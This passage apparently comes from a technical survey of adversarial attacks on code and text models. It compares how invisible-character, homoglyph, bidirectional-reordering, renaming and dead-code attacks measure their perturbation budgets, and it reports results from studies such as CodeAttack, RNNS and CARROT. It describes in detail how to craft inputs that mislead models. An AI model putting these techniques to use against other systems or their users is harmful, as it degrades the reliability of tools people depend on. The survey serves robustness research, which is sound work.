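A large budget can leave the displayed text unchanged, as with the title that held 1,000 invisible characters. At a 100% budget, Wen and colleagues' invisible-character attack doubles the length of the stored program and their homoglyph attack replaces every replaceable character, yet both can leave the program looking the same on screen. In one comparison, Boucher and colleagues allowed ten injections per text and found that their attacks worked about as well as earlier ones that left visible traces.

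It is less certain that Wen and colleagues' programs looked unchanged. They state that every perturbation renders identically to the clean code, but they report no screenshot comparison or check by human readers. The reordering attack is especially doubtful because, under Unicode's display rules, the right-to-left override U+202E also mirrors brackets. If an attacker reverses `array[j]` and places the result after the override, the screen shows `array]j[` unless the attacker has also swapped the brackets.

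The override also ends at a line break, so a block of several lines reversed as one piece would normally appear with its lines in the wrong order. The published algorithm has no separate step for brackets or line breaks, although the function that adds the control characters might handle them. Boucher and colleagues' ten-character sequence avoids the mirroring because it displays each swapped character in its own left-to-right section. Comparing screenshots of the 300 programs before and after each attack would show whether the changes are visible in a given editor and font.

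### Results on newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models, but they altered prose and problem descriptions rather than source code. They can show how these models handle odd characters, but not whether GPT-4o's successors would answer "no" to the JavaScript question.

The largest budgets come from research on preventing cheating in online exams. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character of a problem, giving budgets of 100%, 200% and 300%. They used variation selectors, a group of 256 code points that normally choose between versions of a glyph. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and from contests on Luogu, a Chinese programming site.

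The same budget affected models very differently. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character inserted after each original character, then to 7.0% with two and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner fell from 94.4% to 88.5% with one and solved 70.6% of the problems with three. On the programming problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score dropped from 60.8 to 40.8 with three. Llama 3 models could hardly solve the changed problems. Within a family, larger models did better than smaller ones.

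Inserting invisible characters breaks words into single letters and fills the input with tokens that carry no information. To isolate the first effect, Zhuo and colleagues then gave models the original problems split into single letters, with nothing inserted. Qwen3-30B without its reasoning mode scored 91.4%, compared with 94.1% normally. With one invisible character after each letter, it scored 43.4%, so the uninformative tokens caused most of the drop in its score.

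A character count also doesn't measure how varied the insertions are. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the attack repeated a single variation selector, but only 2.2% when the attack drew at random from all 256. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that a varied pattern is harder for the model to recognize and disregard. This may explain why GPT-3.5 from January 2024 recovered slightly at the 100% level, where Wen and colleagues inserted the same character, U+200C, after every character. An attacker who wants more variety could also use the 130 characters that Li and colleagues found to be invisible, which come from different Unicode categories than the variation selectors.

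The same percentage budget did more damage in longer texts. The researchers put background information that did not affect the answer in front of each problem. The longest addition hardly changed Qwen3-30B's score on clean text, which was 93.2% without reasoning. But with one invisible character after each original one, a budget of 100%, the score was 5.2%, compared with 43.4% for the problem alone. If code behaves similarly, an average over programs of very different lengths will hide a large part of the effect.

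In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) changed only about three characters per question on average. They wanted to discourage students from copying homework into a chatbot. They ran the main experiment on 69 text-only questions with ChatGPT and Gemini, without naming the versions, and report that they could mislead both on every question. This took fewer than two attempts per question on average, though one question took 12 with Gemini.

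Changing more characters did not necessarily do more damage. In one test, Alexander and colleagues altered nearly every character of a well-known problem, which made it difficult for people to read, but the models still answered it. The researchers think the models recognized the problem from their training data and reconstructed the original wording, so they looked for small changes that a model would "repair" incorrectly. In a puzzle about an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that people would read as a 6, and Gemini solved the familiar 8-gallon version instead.

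On another question, which asked for the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, a budget of one character did more damage than a budget of four. When the researchers replaced all four 1s in the question with a homoglyph of 7, ChatGPT read the symbol as π but treated it as a common factor and worked out the pattern. When they replaced only the first 1, ChatGPT treated the symbol as if it were still a 1 and solved the wrong problem.

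The homework experiment does not isolate the effect of homoglyphs, because the researchers sometimes rewrote the question first. In one case they changed the product of x and y to the product of 7x and y, then replaced the 7 with a homoglyph. ChatGPT ignored the 7 and proved that xy is irrational. The statement is true with or without the 7, so the verdict was correct and only the proof was wrong. The researchers chose homoglyphs they considered easy to read, though some look different from ordinary digits, and they report no test with students.

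A small test of commercial models gave a more reassuring result. *The new DDoS*, a blog post by paultendo from early 2026, describes an experiment with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The concern was that replacing one letter of "liability" with a Cyrillic homoglyph might make a model overlook a clause in a contract. According to the post's title, such characters "can't fool LLMs". The test covered eight kinds of attack and three kinds of document, which makes 96 combinations across the four models. It used only a little over 130 calls, so the evidence for any one combination is thin.

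*TinyAttack* (2026) reports much larger effects from visibly unusual characters, such as the decorative letters people use on social media. Performance fell by 29–92% on open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and by 6–88.5% on Gemini and GPT models. The text remains readable, but the changes fail the test of identical rendering. The difference from the contract test may come from the choice of characters, tasks or models, and neither experiment involved code.

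A perturbation can make a model more expensive to run even when the model still gives the right answer. According to the title of paultendo's post, homoglyphs can also multiply the bill for using a model by five, presumably because the tokenizer splits unusual characters into more tokens. Boucher and colleagues measured a related effect in 2021 by searching for injections that slowed a translation model. Reordering, which adds ten characters per injection, slowed it the most.

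## Budgets counted in tokens, names and program locations

Attacks that rename variables or rewrite statements usually measure their budgets in units larger than a character, such as lexical tokens, names, or sites (places in the program where the attack can make a change). The same edit can have a very different size in each unit. Some attacks also set a similarity threshold as a second budget.

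### How CodeAttack chooses and replaces tokens

CodeAttack, Jha and Reddy's method, counts its perturbation budget in tokens. It attacks models that translate, repair or summarize code, using only their output scores.

1. It ranks the tokens by influence. It hides one token at a time behind a mask marker, runs the model again and calculates I(xᵢ) = Σ oₜ − Σ o′ₜ. Here oₜ is the model's score for the correct output token at position t, and o′ₜ is the score when the input token xᵢ is hidden. The paper calls tokens with a high influence "vulnerable".
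2. It proposes substitutes. CodeBERT, which can fill in hidden parts of a program, suggests 50 replacements for a vulnerable token. If the tokenizer has split a long name into pieces, CodeAttack hides all the pieces together.
3. It filters the substitutes. A replacement must match the original in its number and class of identifiers, keywords and arguments (numbers, strings and other literals). It may have one operator more or one fewer, which Jha and Reddy compare to a typing mistake. Brackets and semicolons count as operators.
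4. It tries the remaining substitutes in turn. If the output gets worse by a set amount while the program stays within both limits, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps one replacement and goes on to the next token.

In the experiments, CodeAttack could change at most 40% of the code tokens, and the cosine similarity between the original and modified programs had to be at least 0.5. Elsewhere, the paper describes the cap as a percentage of the vulnerable tokens. The C# functions in the translation data average about 46 tokens, so the first definition allows 18 changes. If only ten of those tokens are vulnerable, the second allows 4. The published algorithm ranks every token, which would make the two caps equal, but according to the text, the attack selects only the top-ranked tokens.

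The choice had little effect on most of the results, because CodeAttack rarely came near either limit. The next table gives the range of averages across the attacked models.

| Task | Tokens changed per program | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Translation between Java and C# | 1.64–2.55 | 89–98% |
| Repair of Java functions | 1.64–2.11 | over 99% |
| Summaries of PHP | 2.57–10.1 | 83–88% |
| Summaries of Python and Java | 3.23–7.43 | 50–99% |

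Jha and Reddy emphasize that CodeAttack needed to change one to three tokens in eight of the nine settings in their main results. The exception was CodeT5 on PHP summaries, where CodeAttack changed 10.1 tokens, more than either of the two attacks designed for ordinary text. It also needed more than three in all six settings for Python and Java summaries, which are in the appendix. These counts are averages, so a few programs may have used most of the allowance.

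In translation from C# to Java, CodeT5 failed after an average of 2.55 changes, or about 5.5% of a typical function. The 40% cap was about seven times that, so the cap alone is a poor guide to the usual change. A study should therefore report both the cap and the amount of change actually made, preferably as an average and a maximum.

CodeAttack's success rates also need careful reading, because it counts a success when the output becomes less similar to a reference answer for the original program. If the attack changes `byte` to `bytes` and the translator copies `bytes` into its output, the score falls even though the model has translated the code it was given. The models date from 2019 to 2021, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

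Staying within the limits did not ensure that the changed code was valid. Three people who knew the languages checked the syntax of 60 randomly chosen programs from each attack. CodeAttack did best, but only 70% of its C# programs, 60% of its Java and 76% of its Python were syntactically correct.

### Counting program locations

*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divides an attack into two decisions, which sites to change and what to put at each one. A site can be a name that the attack replaces or a gap where it inserts a statement. The paper's example function has five sites: two local variables and three gaps for a print statement. An attack that uses two of these sites, renaming one variable to `world` and printing `set` in one of the gaps, makes a model predict that the function is called `delete`.

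For a program P with n tokens, the formula is

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u, subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ k

Each zᵢ is either 0, which keeps the original token at site i, or 1, which replaces it with the token chosen by uᵢ. The budget k is the maximum number of sites the attacker may change.

The example counts a variable as one site, but the formula sets zᵢ to 1 at every place where the variable occurs. Taken literally, the formula would rule out renaming any variable that the program both declares and uses when k = 1. The experiments allow renaming at k = 1, so k presumably counts each variable once.

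Gradient-based search works on continuous values, so Srikant and colleagues let each 0-or-1 value be a fraction during the search, then treat the fractions as probabilities when making the final choice. Their best method alternates between improving the choice of sites and the choice of replacements. It also averages the loss over ten slightly shifted versions of the replacement choices, because the loss otherwise changes too abruptly to guide the search well.

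The target was a small network that predicts function names. The researchers used 2,800 Python functions that it had named correctly, and measured the percentage of name parts it got wrong after the attack.

| Attack | 1 site | 5 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, random replacements | 0% | 0% |
| Random sites, optimized replacements | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Optimized sites and replacements | 23.16% | 43.53% |
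| Optimized sites and replacements, with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

With a budget of one site, the damage ranged from zero to 30%, depending only on how well the attacker searched. Increasing the budget from 5 sites to 20 raised the best attack's success rate only from about 50% to about 60%. A model that withstands a weak search at k = 5 may therefore be less robust than one that fails under a strong search at the same budget, so comparing two models requires the same attack as well as the same k.

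A site budget is also a poor measure of how much text an attack changes. Renaming `b` to `h` and inserting a print statement with a long message each use one site.

### Counting names

One measure of an attack that only renames variables is the number of names it changes. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports this number for its attack, RNNS, along with the change in the length of each name. RNNS draws its replacements from variable names in real code. It first tries 16 preset names in place of each variable to find the variables whose names most affect the model's answer. For each of these variables, it then tests up to 60 candidates in each of up to six rounds, using the results of earlier replacements to decide where to search next.

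Each candidate must satisfy two limits:

1 − cos(E(new), E(old)) < 0.15 and |length(new) − length(old)| < 4

E turns a name into a list of numbers, and cos is the cosine similarity of two such lists. The length of a name can change by at most three characters. RNNS always compares the candidate with the original name, so a series of replacements can't exceed these limits. RNNS doesn't limit how many names can change, however. If changing one variable doesn't fool the model, RNNS goes on to the next until it has tried them all.

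Successful RNNS attacks changed about 3.6 names on average, compared with about 5.4 for MHM, a 2020 attack that searches by random sampling, and about 6 for ALERT. But ALERT usually changed the length of a name less than RNNS did. The change was less than 1.5 characters in 15 of 18 settings for ALERT, compared with 2.02 to 2.54 characters for RNNS.

One of the paper's examples is a short Java program with five local variables, `obj`, `a`, `b`, `out` and `ans`. All three attacks fooled the model. The table shows how many names each attack changed, along with the number of occurrences and added characters, both counted from the printed programs.

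| Attack | New names | Names | Lexical tokens | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNS | `h` | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ALERT | `MATRIX`, `DAYS` | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| MHM | `FastScanner`, `tdigit`, `colArr`, `tempOp`, `number_array` | 5 | 15 | 86 |

Here the three measures rank the attacks in the same order, but RNNS and MHM differ by a factor of five in names and more than seven in tokens. The change in length also does not register a replacement of the same length, so replacing `b` with `h` scores 0, as would replacing `sum` with `xqz`.

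Zhang and colleagues removed the limits on each name to measure how much they reduced the attack's success rate. The rate rose in all 18 settings. The largest gain stated in the text is 8.35 percentage points, but the reported results include a gain of 18.35 points, from 73.39% to 91.74%, for a model that identifies the author of a program. The smallest gain was 1.74 points, so the same two limits constrain an attack much more on one task than on another.

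### One renaming in four units

The Java method below wraps a position around when it passes either end of a circular list. The variable `pos` occurs eight times.

```java
int wrap(int pos, int max) {
    if (pos < 0) pos = pos + max;
    if (pos >= max) pos = pos - max;
    return pos;
}
```

The method has 38 lexical tokens, close to the average for the Java functions in CodeAttack's translation data, and 117 characters, including spaces and the four line breaks. Suppose an attacker renames `pos` everywhere to `p`, `idx` or `position`.

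| Unit | `p` | `idx` | `position` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names changed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lexical tokens changed | 8 (21%) | 8 (21%) | 8 (21%) |
| Change in the length of the name | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Characters edited | 16 (14%) | 24 (21%) | 40 (34%) |

A budget of one name allows all three versions, a budget of 20% of the tokens allows none, and a budget of 20% of the characters allows only `p`. RNNS's length limit would exclude `position`, which is probably the clearest of the new names to a reader. The renaming counts as one site under Srikant and colleagues' example and eight under their formula.

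Renaming only the last `pos` to `idx` changes one token and three characters, which makes it by far the smallest edit in either unit. It also stops the method from compiling, because `idx` is not declared. A token budget that does not require functional equivalence therefore favours incomplete renaming. In one of Jha and Reddy's printed examples, CodeAttack changed one `j` in a C# loop to `jj` and left the others alone. It also replaced the equals sign in `int j = 0` with `>`, which is a syntax error.

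### Dead code and restructuring

Inserting dead code changes no existing token or name, so its size is zero under a budget that counts replacements. A budget that counts added tokens as a percentage must specify whether that percentage is of the original code or the changed code. The statement `if (false);` has five lexical tokens. Inserting it eight times into `wrap` adds 40 tokens, which is 105% of the original method but 51% of the changed one. The insertions use eight sites, or one if the attacker puts all eight copies in the same gap.

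Restructuring creates another problem for token counts because it moves tokens. Suppose an attacker reverses the condition of an `if` statement and swaps its two branches, each 50 tokens long. This is one transformation at one site, and it adds perhaps a single `!`. A position-by-position comparison of the two programs could still mark all 100 tokens in the branches as different.

A budget of one subtree has no fixed size in tokens. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack that parses a program into a syntax tree, which arranges the code by grammatical structure, and deletes one randomly chosen subtree. In the paper's 19-token Python example, the attack removes the comparison `b > a`, which is three tokens. Deleting the subtree one level higher would have removed seven tokens, and the next level nine.

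Another test reorders a program's tokens to follow a traversal of its syntax tree. This keeps every token and name, but the result is obviously scrambled and no longer a working program. On translation between Java and C#, the BLEU scores of four models fell from between 77 and 82 to between 2 and 25. The reordering had much less effect on the models' ability to decide whether two programs did the same job. Their F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false matches) were 91 to 95 before and 82 to 94 after. Chen and colleagues meant the reordering to test sensitivity to structure, not to escape notice.

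Because the size of these changes is hard to define, several attacks limit the kind of edit instead. *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduces CARROT, a set of tools for attacking models of code and training them to resist attacks. The paper rejects edit distance as a limit because renaming a variable can change much of the text without changing what the program does. In CARROT, a change is "small" if it preserves the program's behaviour. The attack may use only transformations from a fixed list, such as renaming an identifier or inserting an empty statement, a branch that never runs or a loop that never starts.

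The formula allows k transformations in a row. The search applies at most one per round and stops after a set number of rounds, so the limit on rounds also limits the size of the change. Usually, the query budget and the perturbation budget are separate.

CARROT has a further limit for dead statements. At each step it either inserts or deletes one, and the probability of an insertion is

r = 1 − (statements inserted so far ÷ maximum number of insertions)

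With a maximum of ten statements, for example, the attack always inserts one when it has added none, inserts one half the time when it has added five, and cannot insert any more when it has added ten. This limits the number of added statements but not their share of the program. The paper also notes that a compiler may remove dead code, so statements that considerably enlarge the source file may add nothing to the compiled program.

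In HogVul, Yang and colleagues write the changed code as c + δ and require it to be functionally equivalent to the original, but their formal constraint puts no upper bound on δ. Under that constraint alone, doubling the length of a function is as acceptable as renaming one variable.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) uses more specific rules. It asks a language model to rewrite the controlling part of a block, such as the line that starts a loop, without changing the body. It may also reorder independent statements, as long as the statements themselves stay the same and any statement that uses a value still comes after the one that sets it. Each rewrite keeps its original position and indentation, which should make the code look more natural.

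Rules like these limit where an edit can spread, but they need to cover every dependency. RNNS's example program contains these two lines:

```java
int a = obj.nextInt();
int b = obj.nextInt();
```

Swapping the two lines gives `a` and `b` each other's values, because each call reads the next number from the input, and the program may then give a different answer. A simple check of assignments would still allow the swap, since neither line uses the variable that the other sets. The method checks for "apparent" dependencies, and whether it would catch this one depends on how it treats calls that share an object.

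### Cosine similarity as a second budget

A similarity threshold can also be written as a maximum distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity. In RNNS, the maximum distance for names is 0.15, which corresponds to a similarity of at least 0.85.

To calculate cosine similarity, an encoder first turns each program or name into an embedding, a list of numbers that is supposed to represent its content. For two embeddings a and b,

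cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, so only their directions affect the similarity. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The value is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A threshold of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60 degrees, and 0.85 allows up to about 32 degrees.

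A rough calculation suggests that CodeAttack's similarity threshold of 0.5 added little to its 40% cap on changed tokens. Suppose that every token in a program is different, that all token embeddings have the same length and are at right angles to each other, and that the program's embedding is their sum. Replacing a share s of the tokens with new ones then gives a similarity of 1 − s. Changing the full 40% leaves a similarity of 0.6, so the attack would always reach the cap before the threshold. Real encoders are more complicated, and a study could settle this by reporting how often each limit stopped the attack.

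Thresholds from different attacks cannot be compared directly. CodeAttack applies a threshold of 0.5 to a whole program, while RNNS applies 0.85 to a single name and uses a different encoder. The direction of the scale can also differ. Yang and colleagues define the "similarity" of two names as 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings, so 0 means the embeddings point the same way and larger values mean the names are less alike. They use this measure to choose candidate names, not as a limit on the finished program.

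Embeddings also depend on the encoder's training data, so two names that often occur in similar code can have similar embeddings even though a programmer would never confuse them. High similarity does not guarantee that the program still compiles.

### What CodeBLEU registers

CodeBLEU was designed to compare generated code with a reference answer, but researchers also use it to compare a changed program with the original. It combines ordinary BLEU, which measures shared sequences of tokens, with a version that gives keywords more weight. It also compares the programs' syntax trees and their data flow, meaning which variables supply the values of which others. Identical programs score 100, or 1 on the scale some papers use.

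Jha and Reddy use CodeBLEU to measure how consistent the changed code is with the original. CodeAttack does not use it as a limit, but their printed examples, all from translating C# into Java, show what would happen if an attack did.

| Original code | Attack | After the change | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| `public string GetFullMessage()` | TextFooler | `citizenship string GetFullMessage()` | 95.11 |
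| `public override void WriteByte(byte b)` | CodeAttack | `public override void WriteByte(bytes b)` | 91.69 |
| `public override void WriteByte(byte b)` | TextFooler | `audiences revoked canceling WriteByte(byte b)` | 63.28 |
| `public override void WriteByte(byte b)` | BERT-Attack | `public override void ; . b)` | 49.87 |

The scores for `WriteByte` reflect the amount of damage fairly well. Altering one type name leaves the score above 90, replacing three keywords lowers it to 63, and destroying the method's name and parameter list lowers it to about 50.

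But the version with `citizenship` has the highest score in the table, and it contains a syntax error that almost any C# programmer would notice. CodeBLEU reflects the change to one token near the start but doesn't account for how absurd the new word is there. In a longer method, a single replacement also affects a smaller part of the score. CodeAttack's version of `GetFullMessage` scored 88.65, so a threshold of 90 would have accepted `citizenship` and rejected CodeAttack's change.

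The score for `bytes` is also misleading because `bytes`, unlike `byte`, is not a built-in type in C#, so the edited method compiles only if the project defines a type with that name. The edit also appears to conflict with CodeAttack's filter, which is supposed to allow keywords to be replaced only with other keywords.

CodeBLEU scores also depend on the kind of attack. Yang and colleagues compared HogVul with ALERT, which renames variables, and DIP, which inserts dead code. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, DIP's average score ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 and ALERT's from 0.29 to 0.53. They explain that dead code adds pieces to the syntax tree but leaves the original tree and data flow intact, so nearly everything in the original still has a match. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore have admitted DIP's average result and excluded ALERT's in all nine combinations, even though both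 attacks aim to preserve what the program does.

Renaming alone may not explain ALERT's low scores, since HogVul also renames variables and scored between 0.80 and 0.96. HogVul may have changed fewer names per program, but Yang and colleagues do not report that number alongside the scores. Without it, a reader can't tell whether any renaming lowers CodeBLEU substantially or only renaming on a large scale does.

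## Why equal percentages are not equal changes

A 20% budget often allows different amounts of change when a study compares two attacks or tests one attack on two programming languages. The percentage depends on what the researcher counts as one change and on the denominator, the total that the budget is a percentage of. Both can vary between attacks, and the denominator also varies between languages. The effect appears even in very short programs.

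### Four attacks on a 200-character program

If a program has 200 ordinary keyboard characters and the budget is 20%, three of the four attacks select the first 40 characters under Wen and colleagues' rules. The deletion attack needs two insertions for each selected character, while the reordering attack adds only two control characters in all. The homoglyph attack applies the 20% only to replaceable characters, so if 90 of the 200 are replaceable, it changes 18.

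The number of bytes added depends on the text encoding. UTF-8, the usual encoding for source files, uses one byte for a keyboard character, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for U+200C or U+202E. The table assumes that all the homoglyphs are Cyrillic.

| Attack at 20% | Code points changed | Length afterwards | Bytes added | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 40 inserted | 240 | 120 | 40 |
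| Deletions | 80 inserted | 280 | 80 | 80 |
| Reordering | 40 reversed, 2 inserted | 202 | 6 | 2 to 42 |
| Homoglyphs | 18 replaced | 200 | 18 | 18 |

The edit distance of a reordering depends on the text. Reversing `array` gives `yarra`, which differs from the original in four of its five positions, but the edit distance is only 2 because deleting the `y` at the end and inserting one at the front is enough. Besides the two control characters, a stretch of code would need no edits if it reads the same backwards and 40 substitutions if it has nothing in common with its reversal.

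Deletions produce more than four times the edit distance of homoglyphs at the same nominal budget. Which attack makes the largest change also depends on the unit, because invisible characters add the most bytes but deletions add the most characters. To give each attack an edit distance of 40, a researcher would have to set the budget at 20% for invisible characters, 10% for deletions and about 44% for homoglyphs.

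Comparing attacks at equal edit distance instead of equal percentages can change which one looks more harmful. At 20%, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 60.33% correct with deletions and 65.67% with invisible characters. But 20% deletions have the same edit distance as 40% invisible characters, with which the model scored 58.00%. The January 2024 version still did much worse with deletions at equal edit distance, so edit distance does not explain the whole difference between the two attacks.

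### Which characters an attack can replace

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their homoglyph budget has a smaller denominator than the others. They say this is why homoglyphs did the least damage overall, and call the homoglyph results "not entirely conclusive". But their printed algorithm does not show the difference, so someone who reimplemented the attack from it alone could replace 40 characters in the 200-character program where the original experiment would have replaced 18.

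There is a reasonable case for using the smaller denominator, the number of replaceable characters. If 45% of the characters are replaceable and they are spread evenly, the first 18 of them lie within about the first 40 characters of the program, so all four attacks reach equally far into the code. Forty homoglyphs would reach to about the 89th character. An attack could not replace 60% of all characters, because only 45% are replaceable. A researcher can therefore keep either the reach or the number of changes equal across the attacks, but not both.

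The choice of denominator affects how much weaker homoglyphs appear than invisible characters. At a budget of 100%, the June 2023 model scored 20 points higher under the homoglyph attack than under the invisible-character attack. If 45% of the characters in the JavaScript programs were replaceable, a fairer comparison would be with invisible characters at a budget of 40%, where the gap is about 10 points. About half the apparent difference would then come from the denominator. Wen and colleagues do not report the actual share of replaceable characters, which would be needed to confirm this estimate.

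That share also depends on the list of homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) has two lists of similar characters, "intentional" and "confusables". Wen and colleagues used the intentional list, whose characters should look identical, because they considered similarity on the confusables list subjective and dependent on the font.

The "confusables" list is much broader. According to another post on paultendo's blog, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, it maps about 6,565 characters to visual equivalents. Its compilers examined candidate pairs in common fonts and removed only those whose characters always looked different at ordinary sizes. They then made the list transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, X and Z also count as confusable. The dotted and dotless `i` are on the list because they look the same once an accent is added,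 although most readers can tell them apart without one.

An attacker who switches from the narrow list to the broad one can change more characters without raising the percentage. If the broad list makes 140 of the 200 characters replaceable, a 20% budget allows 28 substitutions instead of 18. The additional substitutions are also the ones most likely to look different on the screen, so the attack becomes more visible under the same stated budget.

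Some entries on the broad list also replace two characters with one. The Croatian word `ljeto` has five characters, but Unicode has a single character that looks like `lj`, so a look-alike version needs only four. A study could record this change as one replacement, two affected characters or an edit distance of 2.

Other researchers have made their own lists, such as *cross script homoglyphs 05*, a collection for domain names. It starts from version 10.0.0 of the intentional list and removes characters that internationalized domain names don't permit, as well as pairs from the same script. The Unicode Consortium warns that its own data can change between versions. A researcher therefore needs the list's name and version, as well as the percentage, to repeat a homoglyph experiment exactly.

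The same issue arises when an attack uses a probability instead of a cap. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) presents VIPER, an attack that gives each character in a text a probability p of being replaced by a similar-looking one. One of VIPER's character sets covers only the 52 letters from `a` to `z` and `A` to `Z`. Another, based on images of the characters, also affects digits and punctuation.

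Suppose a Java function has 50 characters, of which 28 are letters, 7 are punctuation marks or operators, and the rest are spaces and line breaks. With p = 0.2, the letters-only set gives an average of 5.6 replacements, or 11% of the function. Adding punctuation raises the average to 7, or 14%. Because the replacements are random, the number varies between runs. The standard deviation for the 28 letters is about 2.1, so one run might replace three letters and another eight. A probability sets the expected size of a change but, unlike a true budget, doesn't limit its maximum size.

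### When the same percentage applies twice

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, tested the language model RoBERTa on ordinary text with several character-level attacks. They used the same three levels for every attack, p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but noted that the attacks are "not directly comparable" at the same level.

First, p sets the share of words that an attack selects. The truncation attack then removes the last letter of each selected word. The intruder attack instead goes through the gaps between the letters of the word and inserts a symbol into each gap with probability p, so the percentage applies a second time. Eger and Benz express the number of characters involved as

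truncation: O(p · n) and intruders: O(p² · n · m)

where n is the length of the sentence and m is a limit on the length of a word. The O means "grows in proportion to, at most". For a text of 100 six-letter words, which have five gaps each, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Level p | Letters removed by truncation | Symbols inserted by intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 125 |
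| 0.8 | 80 | 320 |

The two attacks make the same number of changes at the lowest level, but the intruder attack makes four times as many at the highest. With longer words, the intruder attack would start making more changes than the other at a lower level. The difference could be larger in code than in prose because programmers often write long names such as `upperhexdigits`.

Eger and Benz found that intruders were among the most damaging attacks on all three of their tasks. Intruders reduced RoBERTa's performance at labelling parts of speech by more than 80 percentage points. Truncation reduced it by about 10 points at the lowest level and another 10 at the middle level, with little further drop after that. Some of this difference must come from the kind of change, since inserted symbols break up words and a missing last letter usually doesn't. The experiment cannot show how much, because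 at the higher levels intruders also change far more characters.

Even attacks of the same kind can use the percentage differently. With p = 0.2, VIPER replaces about 20% of the characters in the chosen set. The visual attack in Zéroe also substitutes similar-looking characters, but it selects 20% of the words and replaces 20% of their letters, which is only 4% of the letters in the text. Even so, RoBERTa lost more than 40 points at this setting when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

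### The same function in Python and Java

The denominator depends on the programming language, even when the attack is the same. Here is a function that adds two numbers, first in Python and then in Java.

```python
def add(a, b):
    return a + b
```

```java
static int add(int a, int b) {
    return a + b;
}
```

The Python version has 12 lexical tokens, and the Java version has 17. Renaming `a` to `x` changes two tokens in either language, which is 16.7% of the Python tokens but 11.8% of the Java tokens. A 15% cap on changed tokens would therefore forbid the rename in Python and allow it in Java.

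The additional tokens in Java are mostly syntax. Java requires a type for each parameter and for the result, uses braces around the body and ends the statement with a semicolon. Python needs only `def` and a colon. Each of Java's extra tokens increases the budget without adding a name that an attacker can change.

Small differences in style or in the method of counting can be just as important as the language:

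| Version of the function | Characters | Lexical tokens | Share changed by renaming `a` | Within a 15% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31 | 12 | 16.7% | No |
| Python, counting line ends and indentation | 31 | 16 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Python with optional type annotations | 48 | 18 | 11.1% | Yes |
| JavaScript | 40 | 14 | 14.3% | Yes |
| JavaScript without the optional semicolon | 39 | 13 | 15.4% | No |
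| Java | 50 | 17 | 11.8% | Yes |

The second row can occur in practice. Python's tokenizer produces tokens for line endings and for the start and end of indented blocks, since these determine how the program runs. A researcher who uses that tool's token count will therefore allow a change that a researcher who counts only visible tokens would reject.

The 15% cap is close to the threshold for this renaming, and a larger cap would allow it in every version of the function. But a larger cap would still allow some other changes in one language and not in another. CodeAttack's 40% cap, for instance, allows four changed tokens in the Python function and six in the Java one. Either budget is enough to rename both parameters, but only the Java budget is enough to rename the function as well.

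Counting only names removes this difference. Both versions contain five occurrences of names (`add`, `a`, `b`, `a` and `b`), so renaming `a` changes 40% of them in either language. A cap on this percentage needs a higher threshold, though, because 15% of five occurrences is less than one.

A budget set as a percentage of all characters can limit an attack in one language but not in another. Suppose an attacker replaces letters with homoglyphs but leaves the keywords alone so that the program can still run. The names contain seven letters in both languages. A 20% budget allows six replacements in Python, one fewer than the attacker could make, and ten in Java, where it therefore imposes no limit.

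### Comments and whitespace

Comments change the denominator without changing what the program does. Putting `# Return the sum of two numbers.` on a new line above the Python function increases its length from 31 to 64 characters, which raises a 20% budget from six characters to twelve. A token budget usually stays the same because most tools discard comments before counting tokens.

If an attack starts at the top of the file, the comment also determines whether the program still works. In the original Python function, a 20% change affects `def ad` and damages the keyword. In Java, it affects `static int` and stops before the function name. With the comment in place, the twelve affected characters are `# Return the`, all inside the comment, so inserting invisible characters there doesn't change the program's behaviour. A dataset with many opening comments would therefore contain more working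 programs after an attack, even at the same percentage.

Whitespace has a similar effect. Removing every unnecessary space and line break from the Java function shortens it from 50 characters to 40, a 20% change, but leaves all 17 tokens unchanged. Many teams use formatting tools that make larger changes automatically. Python gives an attacker less freedom. This short function fits on one line, but in a longer program with nested blocks, the indentation specifies which statements belong together.

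Indentation also inflates the character count in both languages. A line inside four nested blocks commonly starts with 16 spaces, which count towards the budget even though a homoglyph or renaming attack would not change them. If the project uses tabs, the same line starts with four tab characters.

### Rules about names

Each programming language has its own rules for which characters may appear in a name and when two names are the same. These rules affect how many edits an attacker needs to keep a program working.

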